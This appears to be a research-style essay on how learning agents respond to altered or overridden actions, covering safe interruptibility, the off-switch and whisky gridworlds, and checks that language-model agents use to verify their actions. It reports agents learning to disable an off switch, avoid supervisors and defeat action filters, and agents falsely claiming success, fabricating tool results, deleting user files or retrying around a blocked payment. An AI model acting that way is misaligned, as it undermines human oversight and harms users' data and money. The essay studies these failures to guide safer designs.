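In the standard model, the agent's executed action is the same as its intended action. Suppose instead that an agent would go left with probability 50%, right with 30% and up with 20%, but a supervisor forbids going left. If the supervisor rescales the other two probabilities so that they add up to 100%, the executed policy is to go right with probability 60% and up with 40%.

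The function can describe a jammed motor, a human override or random noise. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before deciding whether to let the agent act.

### Why some learners ignore alterations

For example, a delivery robot at a junction might choose between a detour, for a reward of 8, and a corridor where people work. In the corridor, it can complete the delivery at full speed for a reward of 10 or by creeping for a reward of 7. A supervisor replaces half of the full-speed moves with a stop, which ends the delivery with a reward of 0, but never interferes with creeping. For simplicity, later rewards are not discounted.

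*Q-learning* keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each action in each state. After each step it changes one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state and $\eta$ sets how fast the estimate changes. Langlois and Everitt analyse the version in which $a$ is the executed action.

When the supervisor substitutes a stop, the robot lowers its estimate for stopping, whose true value is 0. It updates its estimate for full speed only when it has driven at full speed, which earns it 10. At the junction, the update rule uses the highest estimate in the corridor, which is 10, as if the robot will be free to take that action. The rule doesn't include the action selection function, which affects only which estimates the robot updates and how often.

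The table therefore converges to the values the robot would have without a supervisor, provided every action keeps being executed in every state. The robot takes the corridor, drives at full speed, and earns 5 on average.

Direct reward maximisation works differently. Evolution strategies, for example, try out many complete policies and favour the ones that earn the most. The search aims for

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$

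and the rewards $R_t$ come from what was executed. Full speed through the corridor earns 5, creeping earns 7 and the detour earns 8, so the search settles on the detour. It has no information about why full speed does badly, and doesn't need any. If some deliveries start in the corridor, it also learns to creep there.

An agent can avoid alterations by moving to a state where they are less likely, as in the detour, or by staying and acting in a way that doesn't trigger them, as in the creeping. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do the first an *adversarial state incentive* and a tendency to do the second an *adversarial policy incentive*. An agent can have either without being hostile towards the supervisor.

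*Sarsa* resembles Q-learning, but replaces the highest estimate in the next state with the estimate for one particular next action $a'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. When something alters the agent's actions, the next action $a'$ could be either the one the agent chooses or the one that is executed.

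If the robot looks ahead using its chosen action, full speed, it values the corridor at 10. This version reaches the same answer as Q-learning as the robot's policy settles on the actions that look best. If the robot instead uses the executed action, which is full speed half the time and a stop the other half, it values the corridor at 5 and takes the detour.

However, the executed-action version does not account for possible alterations to the action it is choosing now. If a delivery starts in the corridor, the robot compares the rewards for each action when executed, which are 10 for full speed and 7 for creeping. It chooses full speed and averages 5, although creeping would earn 7.

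| Learning method | Estimated value of the corridor | Choice at the junction | Choice in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | Corridor | Full speed |
| Sarsa with the chosen next action | 10 | Corridor | Full speed |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | 5 | Detour | Full speed |
| Direct reward maximisation | 7 | Detour | Creep |

Direct search doesn't keep value estimates for individual states, so the 7 in the last row is the corridor's value under the best policy.

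Such differences depend on whether the alterations enter the update's target value. Earlier researchers attributed them to whether a method is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, or *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. But Sarsa with the chosen next action is also on-policy, and it ignores alterations just as Q-learning does.

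Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and the chosen-action version of Sarsa converge under the usual conditions. The executed-action version converges only if it has a stable solution, and they construct a case without one. In that case, the supervisor intervenes only when the policy picks a particular action with probability 1. The action looks best at any lower probability, but the intervention makes it look worse once the probability reaches 1.

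### Safe interruptibility

It can be useful for an agent to ignore a supervisor's interventions when learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors even on dry days, although the person only wanted to protect it from the rain.

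An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions during learning don't stop it from eventually behaving as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. Each interruption still takes effect because it directly overrides the agent's actions.

Their method is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy rather than an event in the outside world. With $I(s)$ as the chance that someone calls for an interruption in state $s$, the executed policy is

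$$\theta_t\, I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t\, I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ might stop the robot or steer it away from a cliff. The system obeys the call to interrupt with probability $\theta_t$, which starts below 1 and rises towards 1 over time. It has to start below 1 because a robot that people always interrupted at the same point would never learn what lies beyond it.

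This means the system will ignore some interruptions during training. One schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions for Q-learning is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ at most 1. With $c = 1$, the system would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less experience of uninterrupted action. Both are undesirable near a real cliff, so it would be better to do this part of the training in a simulator.

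Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning is safely interruptible, that ordinary Sarsa isn't, and that a simple modification fixes Sarsa. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents learning at once. It points out that any policy can be made interruptible, but doing so may change what the agents learn.

### The off switch and the whisky

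*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces two small tests that call for opposite behavior. In each, an agent moves across a grid one cell at a time, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching a goal.

In the off-switch test, the direct path runs through a cell where a supervisor stops the agent half the time. A stopped agent stays there until the episode ends at 100 steps, for a total reward of −100. The agent can prevent this by stepping on a button that disables the off switch, which takes only a few extra steps. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone and accept the interruptions.

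In the whisky test, the agent's goal is to reach a piece of gold, and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points. If the agent drinks the whisky, 90% of its later moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to foresee this and walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network algorithms. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to disable the off switch. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not disable the switch, but it drank the whisky. When they gave Rainbow a Sarsa-style update, it learned to avoid the whisky. They didn't run A2C on the whisky test because A2C doesn't use the kind of exploration that the whisky disrupts.

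Langlois and Everitt then ran four methods on both tests. They used a smaller whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the gold, because purely random moves do less harm in a small space.

| Learning method | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the chosen next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa with the executed next action | Yes | No |
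| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Every method passed one test and failed the other. Q-learning values the cells beyond the flask as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so it treats the whisky as a gain of 5 points with no drawback. For the same reason, it assigns no benefit to pressing the button that disables the switch. The methods that account for the random moves after the whisky avoid drinking it, but they also account for the supervisor and disable the switch. Individual runs of the chosen-action version of Sarsa sometimes alternated between strategies.

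An agent should usually ignore overrides when it learns what to aim for, but it should account for faults and damage. The learning rules above can't make this distinction, because the same action selection function describes both a supervisor who blocks half of the robot's moves and a worn motor that fails half the time.

### Which action should get the credit

The designer can determine whether Q-learning treats an alteration as part of the task by choosing which action the learner records. If the learner records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the alteration. If it records the chosen action, the alteration becomes part of how the world responds to that choice. In the whisky test, a drunk agent that chooses to go right would then learn that this often takes it somewhere else. Its value estimates for the cells beyond the flask would fall, and Langlois and Everitt conclude that Q-learning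 would avoid the whisky.

In the off-switch test, Rainbow's behavior depends on whether it updates its estimate for the action it proposed or the one the system executed. When the supervisor interrupts Rainbow, the agent proposes "left" but the system executes "up", which leaves it where it is. Leike and colleagues report that Rainbow's indifference to the off switch depended on updating its estimate for "up", and they had to change its code to do this. If it had updated "left" instead, it would have learned that the best move through the corridor often leaves it in place, and the button would have become attractive.

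These results suggest that an agent should credit the outcome to the executed action after an override and to the chosen action after a fault. The right choice is less clear for tampering, because an agent that ignores it will keep using a compromised router, while one that learns from it lets the intruder shape its behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong limit their method to interruptions that the designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message, so that not just anyone can interrupt the agent.

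The approach has two practical limits. First, to record an alteration correctly, someone has to know its cause. Second, recording the chosen action turns an alteration into part of the environment only if the alteration depends on what the policy does in the current state, so this doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

Safety layers are the clearest case of altered actions, because they routinely replace the agent's chosen action with another. Suppose a robot stands at a ledge and its safety layer always replaces "forward" with "turn", which earns a reward of 5. Without the layer, going forward would earn −100.

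If the learner credits the chosen action, it records a value of 5 for going forward. The robot has learned that stepping off the ledge is fine, and it will do so if anyone removes the layer. This may be acceptable if the layer is permanent and never fails, since the value is accurate for the robot and layer together, but not if the robot will later work without the layer.

If the learner credits the executed action, it records 5 for turning and nothing for going forward. The robot learns neither to rely on the layer nor that the ledge is dangerous. What it does next depends on its initial estimate for going forward. If that was 0, turning has the higher estimate. If the designer started all estimates at 20 to encourage exploration, the robot will keep proposing to go forward indefinitely. The convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply, because it requires every action to be executed repeatedly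 and the layer never lets the robot go forward here.

A possible remedy is to credit the executed action but also give the chosen action a small penalty whenever the layer replaces it. This works at the ledge, where the estimate for going forward drops to, say, −1 while the estimate for turning stays at 5. The robot therefore learns to turn and has no reason to avoid the ledge altogether.

The same penalty causes trouble when the supervisor intervenes only some of the time. In the delivery example, full speed would earn 10 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 4.5. Creeping, worth 7, would become the best option in the corridor, and the robot would take the detour, worth 8, to get away from its supervisor. A penalty therefore works better for moves that are always forbidden than for occasional human overrides.

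An agent that is penalized for being blocked may also learn to evade the block. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that made the learned filter on its actions fail. If a safety layer always blocks the same actions, designers can avoid creating this incentive by attributing outcomes to the executed action and teaching the agent about the dangers separately, in a simulator or from examples.

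### How far this applies to language-model agents

None of these experiments used a language model, and the proofs don't directly apply to one. The proofs assume that the agent has a table with an entry for every action in every state, and that it experiences each one repeatedly. A language-model agent's state includes the whole conversation so far, which it may never see twice. Rainbow and A2C used neural networks and still behaved as the theory predicts, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on tables, but they were tested on grids of at most 100 cells.

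The question of which action to credit also arises for language-model agents. Developers often train these agents with *policy-gradient* methods, which make the text a model wrote more likely if the episode went well and less likely if it went badly, so they credit the chosen action rather than the executed one. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the methods that aren't safely interruptible without modification. A2C, which disabled the off switch, is a policy-gradient method.

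Suppose a permission check refuses half of an agent's booking cancellations during training, and those episodes score zero. Training will make the agent less likely to request cancellations, including legitimate ones, and will reinforce any phrasing that gets past the check. As in the gridworlds, the learning method that produces these unwanted responses to overrides also produces helpful responses to faults. If a harness garbles commands that contain backslashes, for example, the agent will learn to write commands without them.

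Crediting the executed call is harder with policy gradients than with Q-learning, because policy gradients assume that the model itself generated the action. If a gate substitutes a call that the model had a 1% chance of writing, the standard correction multiplies that example's influence by 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The developer also needs a record of what was executed, which an agent's transcript often lacks. A simpler option is to leave overridden steps out of training, although Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can itself introduce bias.

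*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, it should choose left instead. But a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, and a policy frozen after training on the original ice would keep choosing right and succeed only 30% of the time. The paper therefore counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

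A language model with fixed weights is less rigid than this because it can read about an alteration and respond to it. Kenton and colleagues point out that an agent in a modified-action process makes each decision without seeing whether that decision will be overridden. The agent can see this afterwards if the report includes it. When a gate refuses a call and the harness adds the refusal to the conversation, the refusal becomes part of the state in which the model chooses its next call.

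Under safe interruptibility, an agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. It therefore has no reason to disable the gate, but after a refusal it does have reason to send the same call again. A robot can do little with that expectation while its supervisor holds it in place, but a language-model agent can retry many times or ask for the same change through another tool. It therefore also has to learn in training what a refusal means.

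## Whether agents should check the effects of their own actions

An agent that cannot prevent alterations, and has not learned to expect them, can still look at the world after it acts. If it has asked a booking platform to cancel a car rental, it can look up the reservation and see whether the status has changed, instead of relying on the platform's reply. The argument for making agents do this has three premises:

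1. Reports can be false, so an agent that relies on them will sometimes be wrong about what it has done.
2. Errors compound, because later steps build on earlier ones.
3. The agent knows best what it meant to do, so it is in the best position to notice that something else happened.

Each premise is open to an objection. Checks take time, they can be wrong, and perhaps the software around the agent should do them instead.

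### False reports and the cost of looking

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, measured how readily real services give false reports by sending requests with small mistakes, such as a misnamed search filter, to 15 public research databases. Eleven replied to at least one of these requests with a success code and a plausible but wrong answer. Ten ignored an unrecognised filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large.

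Agents' own accounts of their work are unreliable too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that announce when they have finished, using *AppWorld*, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. It found that 75.8% of these agents' failures ended in a claim of success. The agents often read data from the apps, changed nothing, and declared the task complete. Checking the apps helps only if the agent checks the data it was supposed to change.

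Still, most reports are true, and looking up every result wastes time and money. Timing seems to matter more than frequency. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent that used a verifier only near the end of its work, on 4% of steps, solved 76.6% of its tasks at 1.29 times the usual cost. The agent solved 75.0% when it used the verifier on every fifth step, or 21% of steps. This verifier compared possible next actions rather than inspecting effects, so the result is only a rough guide to when agents should check their effects.

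### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, destroyed a set of files belonging to the product manager Anuraag Gupta. *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (AI Incident Database, 2025) recounts Gupta's published analysis of the failure.

Gupta asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly saw that it could not rename the folder it was working in, so it planned to create a new folder and move the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead. Each file the agent moved was therefore given the same name and overwrote the previous one, until only one remained. When Gupta asked the agent to undo the move, it looked for the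 files in the folder it had failed to create.

Only the first command failed. The moves ran as written but did damage because they depended on the folder existing. Gupta blamed the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which here would have meant listing the folder before moving anything into it. A check after the last move would have found the loss too late to prevent it.

*Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a first-hand report from a user of the coding tool Cursor, describes a similar loss. The agent's script relied on a feature of one command shell but ran in another. Part of each new filename came out empty, so 883 images received the same name and overwrote one another. In this case, no earlier step had failed that could have alerted the agent. In its reply, Cursor recommended printing the planned renames beforehand and making sure that every new name was different.

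Errors tend to start early. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended with the agent confidently asserting a made-up result. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data as soon as it received it, before it had retried anything or lost track of its goal.

However, errors in a check can also compound. In *grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths*, a user on Google's developer forum describes a search tool that wrongly finds nothing when the agent gives it a file's full path. The agent concludes that a piece of code doesn't exist and starts damaging the existing code, so it might have done less harm if it had skipped the search.

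### Who should do the checking

The agent has information that the software around it lacks. Suppose a customer wants to cancel Tuesday's rental, but the agent's command names Thursday's by mistake. Software that receives only the command can confirm that the platform cancelled Thursday's rental, but it will not detect the mistake. The agent can detect it by comparing the result with what the customer asked for.

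But an agent may notice a problem and do nothing about it. Dip and colleagues asked agents how many of a catalogue's 400 records met two or three conditions, while the server silently returned wrong counts. A consistency test could expose the error, and they varied what happened when a count failed it. The results are averages over seven open models:

| Response to a failed test | Wrong answers |
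|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% |
| The agent receives a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% |

In runs with an earlier version of the test, the warnings lowered the agents' stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, but the agents still reported the suspect number 64.4% of the time. Allowing them to give no answer helped a great deal on average, but the error rate still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the number worked on every model, including three versions of GPT-5.6, where wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

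The harness reduced wrong answers mostly by withholding answers rather than finding the right ones. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, it answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 25% for an unguarded agent.

These results favour dividing the work between the agent and the harness. The agent, or a developer who understands the task, specifies what should be true after the action, and the harness tests for it and enforces the result. The harness can't supply the agent's purpose, but it is better than the agent at blocking the use of a number that has failed a test.

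### When a check pays

Let $p$ be the chance that something altered the action, $L$ the loss if nobody notices, and $d$ the chance that the check detects the alteration. The check costs $c$, raises a false alarm with probability $f$ when nothing is wrong, and each false alarm costs $F$. If repairs are cheap, the check pays when

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,F.$$

The left side is the loss that the check can expect to prevent, and the right side is what the check costs.

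Suppose an agent pays a $500 hotel deposit, and the payment has a 2% chance of failing despite a report of success. If it fails, the booking lapses and the customer loses $300. Looking up the payment costs 5 cents, detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm 2% of the time. After an alarm, a person spends $2 worth of time investigating. The check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $300 = $5.40 and costs about 9 cents, including false alarms. It would still be worth making if only about one payment in 3,000 failed. For a reminder email whose loss would cost $1, the same check would prevent an expected loss of only 2 cents and wouldn't be worth making.

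If the agent responds to every alarm by paying again, and the customer can't recover a duplicate payment, each false alarm costs $500. This adds 0.98 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.80 to the expected cost. The check is as accurate as before but now does more harm than good, so its value depends heavily on how the agent responds to the result.

The chance that an action is altered is usually the hardest number to know. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) considers an agent whose tools may have deteriorated without its knowledge. Finding out has no value if the same amount of checking is best either way. For example, when a person handles alarms, checking the deposit is worthwhile whether 1% or 10% of payments fail, so the agent doesn't need to find out which rate applies.

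An agent that checks before acting can also decline to act. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent may use it unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. They prove that, under suitable conditions, as the stakes rise, the best choice changes from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check.

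A check has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Suppose an agent is about to ship an item to an address that has a 10% chance of being wrong. Declining to ship costs $10, and a check costs 50 cents and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The agent should ship without checking if a wrong delivery would cost less than about $26, check if it would cost between $26 and $770, and decline if it would cost more. Above $770, checking isn't enough because an address that passes the check still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, which is too high for such a valuable item.

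### A payment whose confirmation is lost

The agent sends the $500 deposit and the connection times out. Either the bank made the payment and the confirmation got lost, or the request never arrived. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, writes the problem as

$$O(s_{\text{commit}}) = O(s_{\text{no-commit}}),$$

meaning that the agent observes the same thing in both states of the world. Paying again is right in one and pays twice in the other, and no amount of reasoning about the timeout can guarantee the right choice. The agent needs either evidence that separates the two cases or an action that is safe in both.

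To provide evidence that an action worked, a check needs a *postcondition*, a statement about the world that must be true if the action had its intended effect. For the deposit, this might be "the bank's records show exactly one payment of $500 to this hotel for this booking". Leaving out part of the postcondition weakens the check. In Mansoor and colleagues' example of recording an invoice, the postcondition requires that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because checking only that the row exists would also pass a half-finished entry. Software cannot work out a postcondition from the call alone, so someone has to write one for each kind of task.

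The postcondition also has to check the state of the world, not just the tool's reply. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to every tool, and adds a result to the agent's record of trusted facts only if it passes. Its postconditions test whether the result has a valid form and is consistent with the agent's existing information. These tests stop malformed results, but a well-formed false confirmation could pass.

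Mansoor and colleagues let a check return true, false or unknown. The third answer is necessary because many systems take time to show a change, so a lookup straight after a successful payment may still show the old balance. Their procedure, called *verify-before-retry*, works as follows for the deposit:

1. The harness sends the payment.
2. If the bank clearly confirms or refuses it, the harness passes this on and stops.
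3. If the reply is ambiguous, as with a timeout, the harness waits and then checks the postcondition.
4. If the answer is true, it reports success without paying again.
5. If the answer is unknown, it waits and checks again.
6. If the answer is false, it sends the payment again.

If the attempts run out while the answer is still unknown, the procedure returns "failure". Returning "unknown" would be more accurate, because a person who reads "failure" may pay the deposit by hand.

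The check can also be wrong at step 6, because the first payment may still be on its way. The harness can make the retry safe by attaching the same label, called an *idempotency key*, to every attempt at the payment. A bank that supports these keys acts at most once on each one. False alarms then do almost no harm, so checking the deposit is worthwhile again.

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. The harness should compute the key once and save it. If it recomputes the key after the window has passed, the retry gets a new key and the bank may pay twice. If the window is too long, two deliberate payments of the same amount share a key and the bank ignores the second.

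They tested the procedure in 300 simulated runs, all with a small Gemini model. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, half-finished changes and conflicts at three rates. The comparison agent had instructions to retry after an error without checking and to leave out keys. Each cell gives the result for that agent first and for verify-before-retry second, with 25 runs each:

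| Fault rate | Account: success | Account: duplicates | Invoice: success | Invoice: duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% / 100% | 20% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 32% / 0% |
| Medium | 84% / 100% | 44% / 16% | 96% / 96% | 52% / 16% |
| High | 64% / 100% | 72% / 20% | 96% / 100% | 76% / 20% |

The procedure greatly reduced duplicates but didn't eliminate them. The account task had a 100% success rate even though some of its runs also produced duplicates, possibly because the written postcondition covers only the account's status and activation time, not the number of messages. The comparison overstates the procedure's benefit, because few developers would tell an agent to retry blindly.

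A smaller test measured checking and retrying separately. Retrying without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking without retrying in about 80%, and the full procedure in about 72%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but most of the benefit came from learning that the action had already happened.

### Checks that correct false claims

Wang's interface study measured whether checks improve what agents say at the end of a task. It ran each task in matched pairs with the same model, starting state and injected fault, and varied only whether the agent could check the postcondition. The tool's final report was deliberately wrong, claiming either success when the change hadn't happened or failure when it had.

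Across 144 pairs, access to the check reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT received and could use the evidence from the check, but its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors. Some models may therefore need such checks less, at least for avoiding false claims.

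Cautious agents still needed the other protections. When the connection broke mid-task, all three models recovered only if the interface let them resume the same operation. Idempotency keys and similar guarantees reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 points overall, though by less for GPT. Because the researchers injected every fault deliberately, the study provides little evidence of how often agents would benefit in ordinary use.

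### Checks before execution

When an action is irreversible, a check is most useful before the agent acts. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to make the name for the user's home folder point to a temporary folder, and then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. If the model had checked where the name pointed just before deleting the folder, the check would have revealed the mistake.

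*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands before they run. It checks that the syntax is valid, that the named program exists, and that the program's help text lists the options in the command. The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of the commands, 1,986 were valid examples written by people, and the rest each contained a deliberate error.

The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the options check, because help texts are often incomplete. Letting that check skip one ambiguous kind of option cut the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing any more errors. A check typically took 2.55 milliseconds.

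Four in five commands in this test were invalid, far more than in normal use. If 2% of an agent's commands were invalid, only about one alarm in six would be for an invalid command at the 10% rate. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check, and only warning about suspicious options. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid, so the benefit for current agents is uncertain.

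The form of a command also affects whether software can check it. Althoubi compared ways of writing edits to code. An instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 changes the wrong lines if someone has since added a line above them, and a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced fails harmlessly if that text is gone, and such edits never changed the wrong place when the software required an exact match and refused ambiguous ones.

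Althoubi also proposes confirming that a path exists before a file operation, which would have stopped Gemini CLI from moving Gupta's files. But these checks don't account for what the agent intended, and they depend on the command being run faithfully. They won't detect changes that a router or shell makes to the command afterwards.

### Checking through a corrupted channel

Suppose a compromised router discards the hotel deposit and returns a fake confirmation. The agent looks up the payment through the same router, which returns a fake record too. The chance that the payment failed, given that the check found nothing wrong, is

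$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{all clear}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With the earlier figures, an independent check lowers this chance from 2% to about 0.2%. If the router returns "paid" regardless of what happened, $d$ and $f$ are both zero and the chance stays at 2%. The check then costs 5 cents and gives the agent no information, though it may make the agent more confident.

Accidental faults can have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reports that a user named Grigorev lost a live system when a setup mistake on a new laptop misled an agent about what was real and what was safe to delete. The agent meant to remove duplicates, and checking its target against the same setup would probably have given the same wrong answer. Grigorev later regretted letting the agent both make and execute the changes, which removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

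Repeating a question is therefore weak evidence, but a different question can expose some faults even through the same channel. In the catalogue experiment, asking again always returned the same wrong count. The consistency test by Dip and colleagues instead uses the fact that, for any two conditions $A$ and $B$,

$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A),$$

where $N$ is the number of matching records. Suppose 150 samples are human and 60 of those are frozen. A server that ignores the "frozen" filter reports 150 frozen human samples, 150 human samples that aren't frozen, and 150 human samples in total. Since 150 + 150 isn't 150, something is wrong. An intruder could return three numbers that add up, and so could some faults, such as one that miscounts everything in proportion.

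To get stronger evidence, the agent needs to check through a channel that doesn't rely on the component in doubt. A separately wired speed sensor, for example, could have exposed Stuxnet. An agent paying a hotel deposit could read the bank's records over another connection or ask the hotel whether the deposit arrived. If the bank signed its replies, as some researchers propose for model responses, a router couldn't forge them, but the signatures wouldn't help if the bank's own records were wrong.

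### What to do about a mismatch

An agent that finds a mismatch should first pause any steps that depend on the action, though it can continue with unrelated work. Gupta's loss happened because an agent moved files into a folder that might not have existed.

The agent should then report what it tried to do, what it found and what it still doesn't know. Agents do this more reliably when their instructions provide for it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that adding a single sentence naming a failure state reduced dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. The added sentence also gave developers a fixed phrase to search for in the agent's output.

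Repair is the riskiest response because it is another action through a channel that has just failed. It is reasonable when the evidence points to a fault, the agent has permission, and the repair is either reversible or safe to repeat. Resending a deposit with its original key meets these conditions, but recreating a deleted database from memory doesn't. The harness by Dip and colleagues never corrects a suspect value itself and leaves it to the agent to try another tool.

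A mismatch can also result from a legitimate override. Suppose the customer's company blocks the deposit because it suspects that the hotel is fraudulent. The agent checks and finds no payment, so the postcondition is false. If the agent treats this as a fault, it may get around the company's block by sending the payment again or using another card, which an agent that never checked would not have done.

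Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it keeps an agent from repeating a blocked action only if the override tells the agent that the action was blocked. If the agent receives a clear refusal, it stops. If the company's software silently drops a payment instead, the agent sees a timeout, finds that the payment wasn't made, and tries to pay again. An idempotency key, which lets the bank recognize a repeated request, doesn't help because the bank never received the first one. People who build overrides for agents that check their work should therefore make each override return an explicit refusal.

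The definition of success matters too. Wang's study scores reaching the requested state separately from acting correctly, so an agent that stops after losing its authority counts as correct even though the task remains undone. When records or permissions changed between planning and execution, interfaces with stronger safeguards reduced unsafe actions by 50 percentage points. The interface in those tests could block the outdated action, so the tests don't show whether an agent would accept an unexplained override it discovered afterwards.

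When an action is blocked and the cause is unclear, the agent can ask the person who assigned the task before trying again. If the block was a deliberate override, asking respects that decision. If it was tampering, asking alerts the person, provided the message doesn't pass through a compromised router. If it was only a fault, asking delays the task, which might mean losing a hotel room if the agent was trying to pay the deposit. Agents can reduce these delays if they learn in training what different refusals mean, but this doesn't help when no reason is given for the block.

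## Whether people and language models notice outputs they did not choose

An agent can use a lookup to find out that the wrong reservation is gone, but the lookup won't show whether the agent's request was wrong or was changed on the way. An agent that could recognise its own choices could tell these cases apart. People seem to have this ability. Anscombe thought that people know what they are doing without having to observe themselves, and most people would expect to notice if someone else's hand moved in place of their own. Psychologists have tested that expectation for more than half a century, and researchers now run similar tests on language models by secretly changing their text.

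### Why people feel that an action was theirs

The feeling of controlling one's actions, and through them events in the world, is the *sense of agency*. One influential explanation is the *comparator model*, which Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, traces to research on how the brain controls movement. For someone who switches on a light, it works like this:

1. The person has a goal, which is to see the light on.
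2. The brain turns the goal into a motor command that moves the hand to the switch.
3. The brain also copies the command and uses this *efference copy* to predict what the person will see and feel.
4. The hand moves, and the senses supply the actual feedback.
5. The brain compares the feedback with the prediction. If they match, the person feels that the action was theirs. A mismatch weakens the feeling.

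The residual check on a wheel motor has the same structure, but uses a predicted speed instead of a predicted sensation. The model explains why people can't tickle themselves, since a touch the brain has predicted feels weaker.

*Visual capture of gait during redirected walking* (Rothacher, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic experiment by Nielsen in which participants drew a straight line while a mirror showed them either their own hand or, secretly, the experimenter's. The experimenter's hand followed the same line but drifted slightly to one side. Participants unknowingly steered their real hand the other way to correct the drift. Their brains had registered the error, but they still believed the hand they saw was their own.

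In a later experiment, the participant and an experimenter both wore gloves, and a screen showed either the participant's hand or the experimenter's. When both made the same movement, participants mistook the experimenter's hand for their own in about 30% of trials.

The comparator model can explain these mistakes if the brain's predictions are too coarse to distinguish two similar movements. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) tested the model against a simpler theory, in which the brain compares feedback directly with the goal, without using a prediction from the command. In each of two experiments, sixteen people moved a pen on a tablet, with their arms hidden under a cover, to send an invisible cursor into a target. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but the computer sometimes showed the wrong colour.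 Participants then rated their control over the colour from 0 to 100.

The two theories disagree only about misses:

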